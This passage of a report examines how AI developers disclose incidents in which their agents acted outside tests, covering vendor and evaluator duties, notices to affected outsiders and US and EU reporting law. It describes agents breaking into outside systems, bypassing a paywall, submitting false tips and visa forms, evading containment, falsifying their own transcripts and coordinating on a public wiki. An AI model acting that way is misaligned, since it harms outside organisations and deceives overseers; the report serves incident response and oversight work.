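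Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. By September, Google had disclosed an intrusion in a test involving Irregular. Anthropic also found a fourth case, which happened in January but went unnoticed until August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the scale of Anthropic's search.

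These dates suggest that the warning reached Anthropic through the news. In January, a model had gone onto the internet from an environment built by Irregular, but Anthropic began looking only after another company announced a different kind of incident six months later. Anthropic then told Irregular. It is less clear whether Irregular then warned its other clients or whether they searched their own logs because they had read about Anthropic.

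Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few interactions with its test environments, and that some models then took offensive actions in the real world. The company told Semafor that this was neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated cyber action, and that there were no "current open issues". The first point is fair, since a model that uses a connection somebody left open hasn't broken out of anything. The second implies that new tests are safe to run, but clients also need to know which of their old tests had a live connection.

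Anthropic's models had relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and not on any previously unknown software flaw. There was therefore no product to patch and no CVE entry that might have alerted Irregular's other clients. Unless Irregular told them about the problem, they had to rely on the press.

Irregular could have warned its clients without revealing anyone's secrets. It could have sent every client a notice that listed the exercises in which machines could reach the internet, gave the dates when they could, and asked the client to check its runs. The notice could have left out whose test exposed the problem, which model was involved and how it scored. If Irregular had kept records of its network settings, the list would also have let Anthropic start with the runs most at risk rather than search hundreds of millions of transcripts.

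In a letter dated 10 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), 22 members of the US Congress asked Anthropic whether it had verified the integrity of Irregular's environment, why Irregular had not detected the incidents, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review Irregular's logging and monitoring. They also asked whether Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about any previously unknown flaws its models discovered, and whether other users were still exposed. A client would benefit from settling these questions with an evaluator before the first test.

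### When a model quietly changes

A platform can behave differently from what its users expect without having a security flaw. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how readers of the model's 319-page system card, which documents its testing and safeguards, found that Anthropic would send some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. AI researchers objected. The next day, Anthropic said that users would see whenever a flagged request fell back to another model, Opus 4.8, and that its API (the interface other software uses to access the model) would return a reason for each refusal. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction.

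Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but customers had no indication when it affected a particular request. Anyone measuring a model could therefore record the answers of two models under one name. If an operator used Fable 5 to review its own AI research agents, a weaker model might have done part of the review without the operator knowing.

Accidental changes to a platform can look the same from outside as deliberate ones. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic attributed a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs, and said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. An operator that notices weaker answers therefore has good reason to describe what it observed without accusing the vendor.

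The operator should first check that the change is real. Suppose it runs the same 200 tasks every week and the pass rate falls from 80% to 70%. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 × 2/200, or about 4.3 percentage points. The fall is 2.3 times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 tasks, the standard error would be almost 14 points, and chance could easily explain the same fall. The operator should also compare results by topic, because a change that affects only one kind of request may not show up in the overall average.

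The report to the vendor should then include:

- the times and identifiers of the affected requests
- the model that the operator asked for, and the model named in the response
- the settings, and the service through which the requests went
- a few prompts that the operator is free to share, with answers from before and after the change

The operator should ask the vendor directly whether another model or a changed version answered the affected requests, and since when. The vendor's support or account team is usually the right recipient. If the change exposed data or disabled a safeguard, the security team needs to know too. Customers who buy access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI should also tell the cloud company, since the fault may be there. If the operator has given clients results that depended on the model, it should tell them which results are in doubt.

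An operator has much less reason to keep this kind of finding private while the vendor responds. The usual argument for delay is that attackers could exploit an unrepaired flaw, but a drop in answer quality gives them little to exploit. A deliberate safeguard is a partial exception, because a detailed list of the requests that trigger it could help people evade it. The operator can publish that substitutions are happening and give that list only to the vendor.

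### Reporting flaws in AI models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, including security vulnerabilities and other harmful or undesirable behaviour. It recommends a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers, so that developers can reproduce flaws and sort them by urgency more easily. It also recommends that developers run broad disclosure programmes and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Finally, it calls for shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it may affect.

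The third recommendation addresses flaws that affect several developers at once, which ordinary coordinated disclosure handles badly. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, often works on models from several developers, so a researcher who reports it to only one leaves the others exposed. Irregular's clients were in a similar position, though what they shared was a test environment.

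A central body would have drawbacks, since it would hold a valuable collection of unrepaired flaws and have to decide which competitors to trust with them. Reports about behaviour can also be vague, and a developer could receive thousands of complaints about answers that someone merely disliked. The standard form should help, because it requires complainants to give a version and a way to reproduce the problem.

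Vendors have adopted parts of this. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI offered payments for jailbreaks that defeated their protections against biological misuse. These programmes were much narrower than what Longpre and colleagues proposed, and OpenAI's required participants to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential, so they could not warn other developers. Anthropic's change to Fable 5 should improve reports, although it was not a reporting programme, because users who receive a reason for a refusal can quote it. Software vendors such as JFrog have a more established reporting process because they can use the CVE system. That system mostly covers flaws in software products, and a model that starts giving worse answers would not normally get a CVE number.

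### Contracts and blame

A contract may restrict what an operator can report. Confidentiality clauses often cover what a customer learns about a vendor's product, which can include its faults. Some database licences also forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission. Under a similar clause, an operator could tell a model's vendor about a silent downgrade but would need permission to publish the measurements that proved it.

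Terms of use can also discourage private reports. Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using its models to create competing AI systems, and the company cited this as part of its reason for the Fable 5 restriction. To report that the safeguard had flagged legitimate work, a customer would need to send Anthropic the flagged requests, and might worry that Anthropic would treat them as evidence of a breach. The legal protection that Longpre and colleagues proposed would help if it covered paying customers as well as researchers.

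Better terms are easier to negotiate before anything has gone wrong. The contract should let the operator report faults to the vendor, affected outsiders and authorities despite any confidentiality clause, and publish them after a fixed period if the vendor doesn't respond. It should also require the vendor to warn the operator when another customer's incident reveals a relevant fault. An evaluator will need matching permission from all its clients, or its promise of confidentiality to one may stop it from warning the rest.

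The vendor and the operator may each have reason to blame the other. OpenAI emphasises that nobody had known about the Artifactory flaws. JFrog fixed them but pointed out that OpenAI was hosting the software itself and that agents could use even a leftover upload credential as a shared memory. Both accounts are consistent with the known facts. Modal's position was clearer, because agents had taken over an application that one of its customers had left open without a login. OpenAI's report includes Modal's statement that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way".

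In Irregular's case, the choice of noun affects who seems responsible. "Misconfiguration" suggests that whoever ran the machines made a mistake, whereas Anthropic wrote of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) to say that a misunderstanding had left the environment connected. Anthropic had set the targets and told its models that they had no internet access, while Irregular operated the environment. The best evidence would be any written agreement between the two companies about the connection from before the tests, along with Irregular's network settings and Anthropic's prompts from the same dates.

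The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes Irregular's investigation as running in parallel with Anthropic's, but Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic conducted its review with Irregular. Two investigations are useful if each company can see the records the other relies on. The companies could first agree on a timeline, then each write its own account of why the machines had a connection. Neither should wait to settle who was at fault before warning other clients. An operator should also send the vendor the technical facts separately from any analysis its lawyers commissioned, because sharing that analysis can forfeit privilege.

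## What is owed to outsiders affected by an agent's actions?

An affected outsider may have had no dealings with the operator and may not know that anything has happened, whereas a vendor usually has a contract with the operator and an address for reports. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests with Irregular. By 30 July 2026, Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Until the operator contacts them, outsiders may not know to block the agent's way in, replace stolen credentials or save their own logs.

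### Four dates

Four dates matter when assessing delay in a case: when the agent acted, when the operator noticed, when the outsider was told and when the public was told. How soon the operator notices depends mostly on its monitoring, and how soon it then tells the outsider depends on its decisions. Once told, the outsider may also have a say in when the public is told.

The table covers six cases. All dates are in 2026, and the day counts start from the agent's first known action.

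| Case | Agent acted | Operator noticed | Outsider told | Public told | Days from action to telling the outsider | Days from noticing to telling the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 | 1 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April, exact dates unknown | 24 July | 27 July, though one had not been reached by 30 July | 30 July | 88–117 for the earliest | 3 |
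| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 84 | At least 29 |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 81 | 9 |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August, disputed | Late September | 8 October | By 10 October | 130–160 for the May form | About 1–2 weeks |
| Public wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May to 2 July | Possibly 21 June | Unknown | 4 September, by researchers | Unknown | Unknown |

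The Medicare case began when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September and criticised OpenAI's delay. The familiar figure of 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email combines an American date for the breach with an Australian date for the email. It was already 19 June in eastern Australia when the agent got in, so the gap was 83 days in either country's time.

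Philadelphia police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip and nine more to report it. A strict rule on prompt notice could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. To shorten it further, Anthropic would have had to review its test runs sooner. Detection also accounted for most of the Medicare delay, up to 55 of the 84 days.

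The visa dates are less certain. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted all 20 forms between May and August 2026, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official as saying that the agents submitted 19 of them in August 2025. If that is right, the department waited more than 400 days to hear about most of the forms. The late-September date comes from a White House statement about a group of incidents that Anthropic disclosed together, so Anthropic may have found the visa forms on a different day from the others.

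### The wiki nobody was told about

The wiki case has the most gaps. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, independent researchers describe about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had timed research questions to answer and were supposed to have read-only internet access, but they shared answers on DSE Wiki, a German-language site with only 20 edits in the previous decade.

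The site's administrator had to clean up after the agents. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the administrator was deleting about 100 pages a day at the peak while the agents created about 400. Nine times, the agents replaced the front page with their own links and the administrator restored it.

The researchers found that visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI began viewing the wiki on 21 June. The agents stopped posting the next day, except for a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison (2026) includes this burst in his timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The researchers infer that OpenAI staff had found out and probably intervened. The visits are good evidence that somebody at OpenAI had seen the pages, but weaker evidence of what they understood or whom they told. The agents' task might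 also have ended for some other reason.

OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, a day after the researchers published. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026), Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials learned of it weeks earlier but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Even if there is no standard for what to tell the public, OpenAI hardly needed one to write to the administrator. In a few sentences, it could have explained that its software made the edits and had been stopped, listed the pages, and offered to help remove them.

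Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that laboratories should no longer decide for themselves whether to disclose such events. The case at least partly supports him, because outsiders could find the wiki's public pages without OpenAI's help, whereas an intrusion into a private system would not leave a trail that researchers could read.

### What counts as noticing, and as telling?

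An operator can make its response look faster by choosing a late date for when it "noticed". OpenAI's delay is less than a day if counted from when it linked the activity to Hugging Face, rather than from the previous day's alert. For the wiki, the difference could be weeks, because the employees who apparently viewed the pages in June may not have been the officials who could decide to disclose them. An outsider should therefore ask both when anyone at the operator first saw evidence of the activity and when someone recognised that it involved an outsider.

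An operator should consider an outsider informed only when a person there has acknowledged the message. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds that the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The agency was responsible for part of that delay, but OpenAI had just spent at least four weeks on the matter and could have telephoned or asked the country's national cyber agency for the right contact.

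### Records have to travel both ways

The Hugging Face case shows why an operator may need an outsider's records to understand its own incident. Credentials, a hostname and a storage account linked the two companies' investigations, but some of these links were stronger evidence than others. OpenAI says the matching credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same event, which was sensibly cautious because many people can obtain the same stolen credentials. The hostname belonged to OpenAI's Artifactory server, and an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use it. The agents had used the storage account from 9 to 13 July, which covered the dates of the intrusion.

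Neither company could have made the match alone. It also depended on OpenAI preserving the files in the storage account before removing them from public view. If OpenAI had deleted them to stop the leak, it could have lost the credentials that led it to call Hugging Face.

The companies may have missed a chance to investigate earlier. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname by 17 July and had shared it when OpenAI enquired as a customer, OpenAI could have searched its own records two days before its alert. Those two days could have mattered because, on 19 July, agents in a new test used material left behind by the earlier ones to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's research environment. But Hugging Face had reason to be careful. It didn't know who had attacked it, and details sent to every customer who asked might have reached the attacker.

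Some outsiders are easy to overlook because the operator can't reach them directly. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them to other agents. Those users needed to know that anyone on the internet could use their accounts. Hugging Face could contact them, but OpenAI needed to share its list of the affected users before either company could be sure that all 14 had been warned.

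### What a notice should contain

A useful notice lets the outsider search its own systems and make them safe without waiting for a full investigation. It should include:

- the times of the first and last known access, with the time zone (the two dates for the Medicare breach show why)
- the accounts, network addresses and hostnames that the agent used
- the data that the agent read, copied or changed, and where any copies are now
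- the credentials to replace, identified by their last few characters if the notice goes by ordinary email
- anything the agent left behind, such as files or new accounts
- the evidence that the operator has preserved, and the logs that the outsider should save
- whether the activity has stopped, what is still uncertain, and when the operator will write again
- a named contact who can answer technical questions

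An outsider whose data an agent has copied needs to know exactly where the copies are, sometimes urgently. In July, OpenAI's agents put some of Hugging Face's private data into public datasets on Hugging Face's own site, where other people might have downloaded it.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia was fairly informative. It named the affected page and a data file, and explained that the model had run commands on the server without an account or password, read program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Most of this information would have been just as useful in August.

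The operator can usually leave out its lawyers' analysis, the full transcript, the contents of the test, the names of other affected outsiders, and the details of an unrepaired flaw in software that this outsider doesn't use. It should disclose how the agent got into the outsider's system, because the outsider has to close that route, and what the agent was looking for. For example, Hugging Face could check its systems more efficiently if it knew that the intruders wanted material about a particular cybersecurity test.

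An operator may have a good reason to withhold information from the public but not from the affected outsider. In July, Anthropic said it would publish one lightly redacted transcript and hold back others to protect the organisations involved. It could still have given each organisation the parts that concerned it, since each was already entitled to know its own confidential information.

### Outsiders left unnamed

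OpenAI says it found no evidence that its agents had affected the storage company it calls "Organization 1" beyond the one account they used there. Leaving the company unnamed kept it from being linked to a famous intrusion when it may have done nothing wrong. But the account's owner is also an affected outsider, and telling the company doesn't guarantee that the owner finds out.

Anthropic also did not name the affected organisations in its report of 9 October, which covered the police tip and other unintended actions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, according to the company, some of them had asked not to be named. An organisation may reasonably fear that publicity will attract more intruders before it has repaired its systems. The Philadelphia police nevertheless identified themselves that morning, and the State Department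 separately confirmed the visa figures.

Anonymity is harder to defend when the outsider is a public body. During a statistics project at Anthropic, Claude bypassed a fee for vote counts published by the US state of Georgia. Anthropic says that Claude did not enter the voter registration system or change any voting records. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* relays an Axios report, based on one unnamed source, that Anthropic told the state and the White House weeks before the public learned which state it was. The same source said that the White House had unsuccessfully urged Georgia to disclose the incident sooner. With midterm elections approaching, voters had an interest in hearing from their own officials what the incident had and had not affected.

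A fair arrangement would let the outsider announce the incident first and choose whether to be named by the operator, but only for a fixed period. The outsider should lose these rights sooner if its users need to act to protect themselves. Without these limits, an operator could keep an incident quiet indefinitely by citing an embarrassed outsider's wishes.

### Wait for certainty, or send an early notice?

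According to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI explained the Medicare delay by saying it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. The company has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Operators have reason to wait before notifying outsiders, because a mistaken notice can send an outsider's staff searching for an intrusion that never happened or lead them to blame the wrong company. The risk grows with the number of runs reviewed. OpenAI's search covered billions of agent runs, and if automated scanning wrongly flagged one run in a million, it would produce 1,000 false alarms per billion runs. A person needs to check the evidence before the operator notifies anyone.

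Australia also had to correct early information. When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, he said that agents might have affected three other health and crime-statistics websites. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, later said that the activity there appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The correction did little visible damage, and it would have done even less if OpenAI and the agencies had resolved the question privately in August.

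The best argument for notifying outsiders early is that an operator often can't be certain without evidence they hold. If OpenAI had waited for certainty on 20 July, it would have been waiting for evidence that only Hugging Face had.

Early notice also helps outsiders preserve evidence. If Services Australia had kept its server logs for 60 days, those from 18 June would have expired on 17 August. A notice on 12 August would have left five days to save them, while the email of 10 September would have arrived 24 days too late.

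The other cases in the table also mostly favour early notice. Anthropic told the three organisations, or tried to, three days after finding the intrusions, and two of those days were a weekend. It published its account three days later and said it would correct any details that changed. In Philadelphia, there was much less to investigate because the agent had submitted one form and Anthropic had the text. The nine-day wait does not seem to have benefited the police.

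The table gives little evidence that delays in notifying outsiders made the damage worse. The police department's spam filter stopped the tip, the State Department processed none of the visa forms, and Marles said that the Medicare portal held aggregated statistics rather than patients' records. Anthropic and OpenAI were partly lucky, because if the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent up to 81 days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

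An operator should notify the outsider as soon as a person has confirmed that its agent probably reached the outsider's system, normally within a day or so. The operator should separate what it knows from what it suspects, and correct the notice as the investigation continues. Prompt notification would not have shortened the weeks before anyone noticed the incident, which made up most of the delay in the Medicare and police cases.

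### Data-breach laws cover only part of this

Data-breach laws require notice in some cases, but mainly for personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must tell the people concerned without undue delay if a breach is likely to put them at high risk. Australia's law applies when a breach is likely to cause someone serious harm, and organisations have up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach. Since January 2026, California has generally required businesses to tell affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach.

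Such laws would do little for most of the outsiders in the table. A false police tip and thousands of unwanted wiki pages don't expose anyone's personal data, and aggregated health statistics normally don't either. Hugging Face might have duties to its users if the data and credentials the agents took identified people.

The laws also place the main duty on the organisation that held the data. Lawmakers had in mind an intruder who hides, so they had little reason to require the intruder to inform the victim. An operator that discovers a break-in by its own agent may be the only party that knows about it. Until the outsider learns of the breach, it can't warn its users, and its legal deadlines may not start. The GDPR requires a company that processes data for another organisation to report breaches to that organisation promptly, but an operator whose agent broke in would not ordinarily have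 that role.

The GDPR is more helpful as a model for the notice itself. An organisation reporting a breach to a regulator must describe the kind of breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the measures taken, and give a contact. If it doesn't have all of this at once, it can supply the information in stages. An operator could easily give an affected outsider the same kind of information, also in stages if necessary.

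On 9 October, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, as Ghaffary reported. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said the process was "not optional", though PJ Media points out that its statement gave no penalty for failing to notify. According to MeriTalk, the force's head, Jay Clayton, said it had also told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. Anthropic would need each organisation's permission to do that, since patching a system without permission would be a second uninvited change to it.

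## What must be reported to governments?

A government that receives reports from many developers can compare incidents across them, which a single vendor or affected outsider usually can't do. As of December 2026, however, a US developer whose agent breaks into another company's systems often has no duty to report it to any American government. California has a reporting law for AI developers, and New York's takes effect in January 2027, but both mostly cover incidents that injure people or do enormous damage.

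The table compares the main rules. The EU row combines the AI Act, which imposes the duty, with the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply.

| | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Contents | Who may see it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A "critical safety incident": theft of a model or loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use | The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general, who may share it with other officials | Up to $1 million per violation,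 for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of similarly large models | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same four items | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share it with other government bodies | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
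| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, duty in force since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | A serious incident, including serious harm to health, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" in the Act, and 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm | The harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the response and a root-cause analysis | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
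| US securities rule, in force since December 2023 | Companies with publicly traded shares | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | Nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the company | Everyone | Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

Law firms disagree about whom California's duty covers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as a duty of large developers, while National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) applies it to all frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a model above the computing threshold. The statute supports the broader reading because it requires "a frontier developer" to report. The civil penalty applies only to large developers, those with more than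 $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller developer that fails to report breaks the law without risking that fine.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, a difference that Pozza, Scott and White call a marked departure in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. When the deadline starts also matters. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which predates the final amendments, developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which gives a developer more room to argue that it was still investigating.

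Illinois has also followed California's model with SB 315. A developer shouldn't assume that the Illinois deadlines match California's, since New York's don't.

The California, New York and EU duties in the table all apply to companies that develop very large models. An ordinary business that runs an agent on somebody else's model has no duty under them, even if its agent causes harm. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for this reason. They argue that an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed are better guides to risk than the computing power used to train the model.

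Matias and Zhang also point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't observe incidents on other people's machines. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If somebody released such a worm, the model's developer might know no more about it than the public. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend to every company involved in a deployment.

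### Why did the Hugging Face incident fall below California's threshold?

According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities about it. These outcomes are compatible given how the two laws are worded.

Two of the four triggers in California's definition, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control, count only if they result in "death or bodily injury". OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, but they didn't physically hurt anyone.

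Another trigger is harm from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this to include a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes the break-in. But the definition also requires a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported anything close to that.

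The remaining trigger, which is the hardest to dismiss, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Some of the agents in July had falsified entries in their own transcripts to avoid disqualification. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. However, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law doesn't explain how much of an increase is material. Officials could reasonably decide that a few small, obvious falsifications fell short of this. They could also consider the falsifications together with weeks of evaded containment and an attack on another company, and decide that the requirement was met.

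The EU's definition sets no minimum number of victims or sum of money. It covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to any of several harms, including "serious harm to property or the environment". It is debatable whether the intrusion caused serious harm to Hugging Face's property. The case for reporting is clearer under the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a developer's model and gives cyberattacks as an example.

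OpenAI's notification doesn't prove that the AI Act required one. Most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the Act excludes some research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the exclusion would not cover that model if OpenAI already offered it in the EU. The European Commission also had no power to fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in.

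New York's law would not have required a report even if it had been in force in July. Its definition of a reportable incident closely follows California's, and its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet that definition.

The deadlines would have mattered little in this case anyway, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July, the day after it linked its agents to Hugging Face. Counting from 20 July, New York's deadline would have been 23 July, the Code's 25 July and California's 4 August. Deadlines would matter more in a case like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI knew about by 12 August. A 15-day rule that covered it would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

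The US securities rule did not apply because OpenAI and Hugging Face were private companies. It may soon apply to other developers. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, according to a photograph caption in Hoefer's article.

Even for a public company, the rule suits agent incidents poorly. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event that endangers the company's own systems or the information in them, so it doesn't cover an attack by the company's agent that endangers only someone else's systems. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents also took over software inside OpenAI's research environment, which could have met that part of the definition. The company would then have had to decide whether a reasonable investor would consider the incident important, rather than whether it was dangerous.

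According to a September 2026 CNA explainer, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may still have no clear duty to disclose it unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or some other specific trigger. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead consumers about safety, but this discourages false claims and gives companies much less reason to volunteer an incident.

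### The White House demands immediate disclosure

The federal government first tried to close this gap after a much less harmful event than the July break-in. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force took its first "action" in response to Anthropic's disclosure that a model had submitted visa applications. California's law would not have required a report on the applications either, because they injured nobody.

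The Super Intelligence Force's statement of 9 October described disclosing and remedying incidents as a national security obligation but named no means of enforcement, according to an Axios report relayed in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A week later, the force warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

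Developers have political reasons to obey the demand, whether or not it is legally binding. The federal government buys their products and could cause them trouble in other ways. But the force is not a regulator, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out, and no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government. The force's head, Jay Clayton, seems to have recognised this. MeriTalk reports that on 17 October, eight days after the demand, he said the force was considering mandatory reporting requirements.

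A demand to report "immediately" is also weaker than it sounds if it doesn't specify when the time starts. If the time starts at detection, the demand would not address delays like the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the false police tip. A useful rule would set a deadline that starts when someone at the company first has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and would separately require monitoring that can detect incidents.

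Companies also need to know where to send a report and what to put in it. At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, according to Hoefer.

### What the voluntary federal practices add

The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their *Key Practices*, which are more detailed than the White House's demand and openly voluntary. The ten practices are grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say they may also suit businesses that deploy such agents.

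The definition of a control incident improves reporting mainly because it depends on what the agent did, whereas reporting under California's law generally depends on how much harm resulted. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders, so the definition isn't limited to hacking. The Hugging Face break-in would easily qualify, without any official having to estimate the damage first.

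Under the response practices, an operator should preserve evidence, reconstruct what its agents did, and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the evidence includes the training, evaluation and deployment environments, as far as investigators need them. That evidence would include a server like the copy of Artifactory that OpenAI replaced on 6 July.

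A root-cause analysis and an after-action report come next. The operator should check that its monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting its agents. Such a check might have revealed the second route to the internet before OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, though nobody yet knew about the flaw that made that route possible.

The evidence practices call for monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar would add the records of accounts and access tokens, which agents don't write themselves. He works for a security vendor and has an interest in selling more monitoring, but the suggestion is sound. Stolen credentials were central to the July incident, and these records would show where someone had used them.

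The reporting practices cover affected parties, the government and the public. An operator should first meet any legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. It should then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with two federal centres, at NIST and the NSA. Finally, where appropriate, it should share details with the public as early as feasible.

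Including near misses is valuable because the state laws don't cover them. For example, a report to NIST on the OpenAI agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May would have given officials early warning of the behaviour that led to a real escape later that month. Under the EU's Code, developers are expected to include data on related near misses when they report a serious incident, but they don't have to report a near miss on its own.

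The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work. They say that some practices may depend on an incident's severity, but for now they ask each organisation to set its own criteria and scores. Two companies could therefore score the same event differently, which would make their reports harder to compare. A common scale for the agent's actions, the access it gained and the resulting harm would be more useful than a longer list of practices.

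The centre at NIST may also struggle to use what it receives. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the centre has no permanent leader, gets $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that political pressure could alter or mute the staff's findings, while supporters think the change could bring the centre more influence and money. Developers may hesitate to report candidly to a centre whose independence is in doubt, and the public can't easily tell whether the centre is learning anything if it publishes nothing.

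### Has Congress made reporting mandatory?

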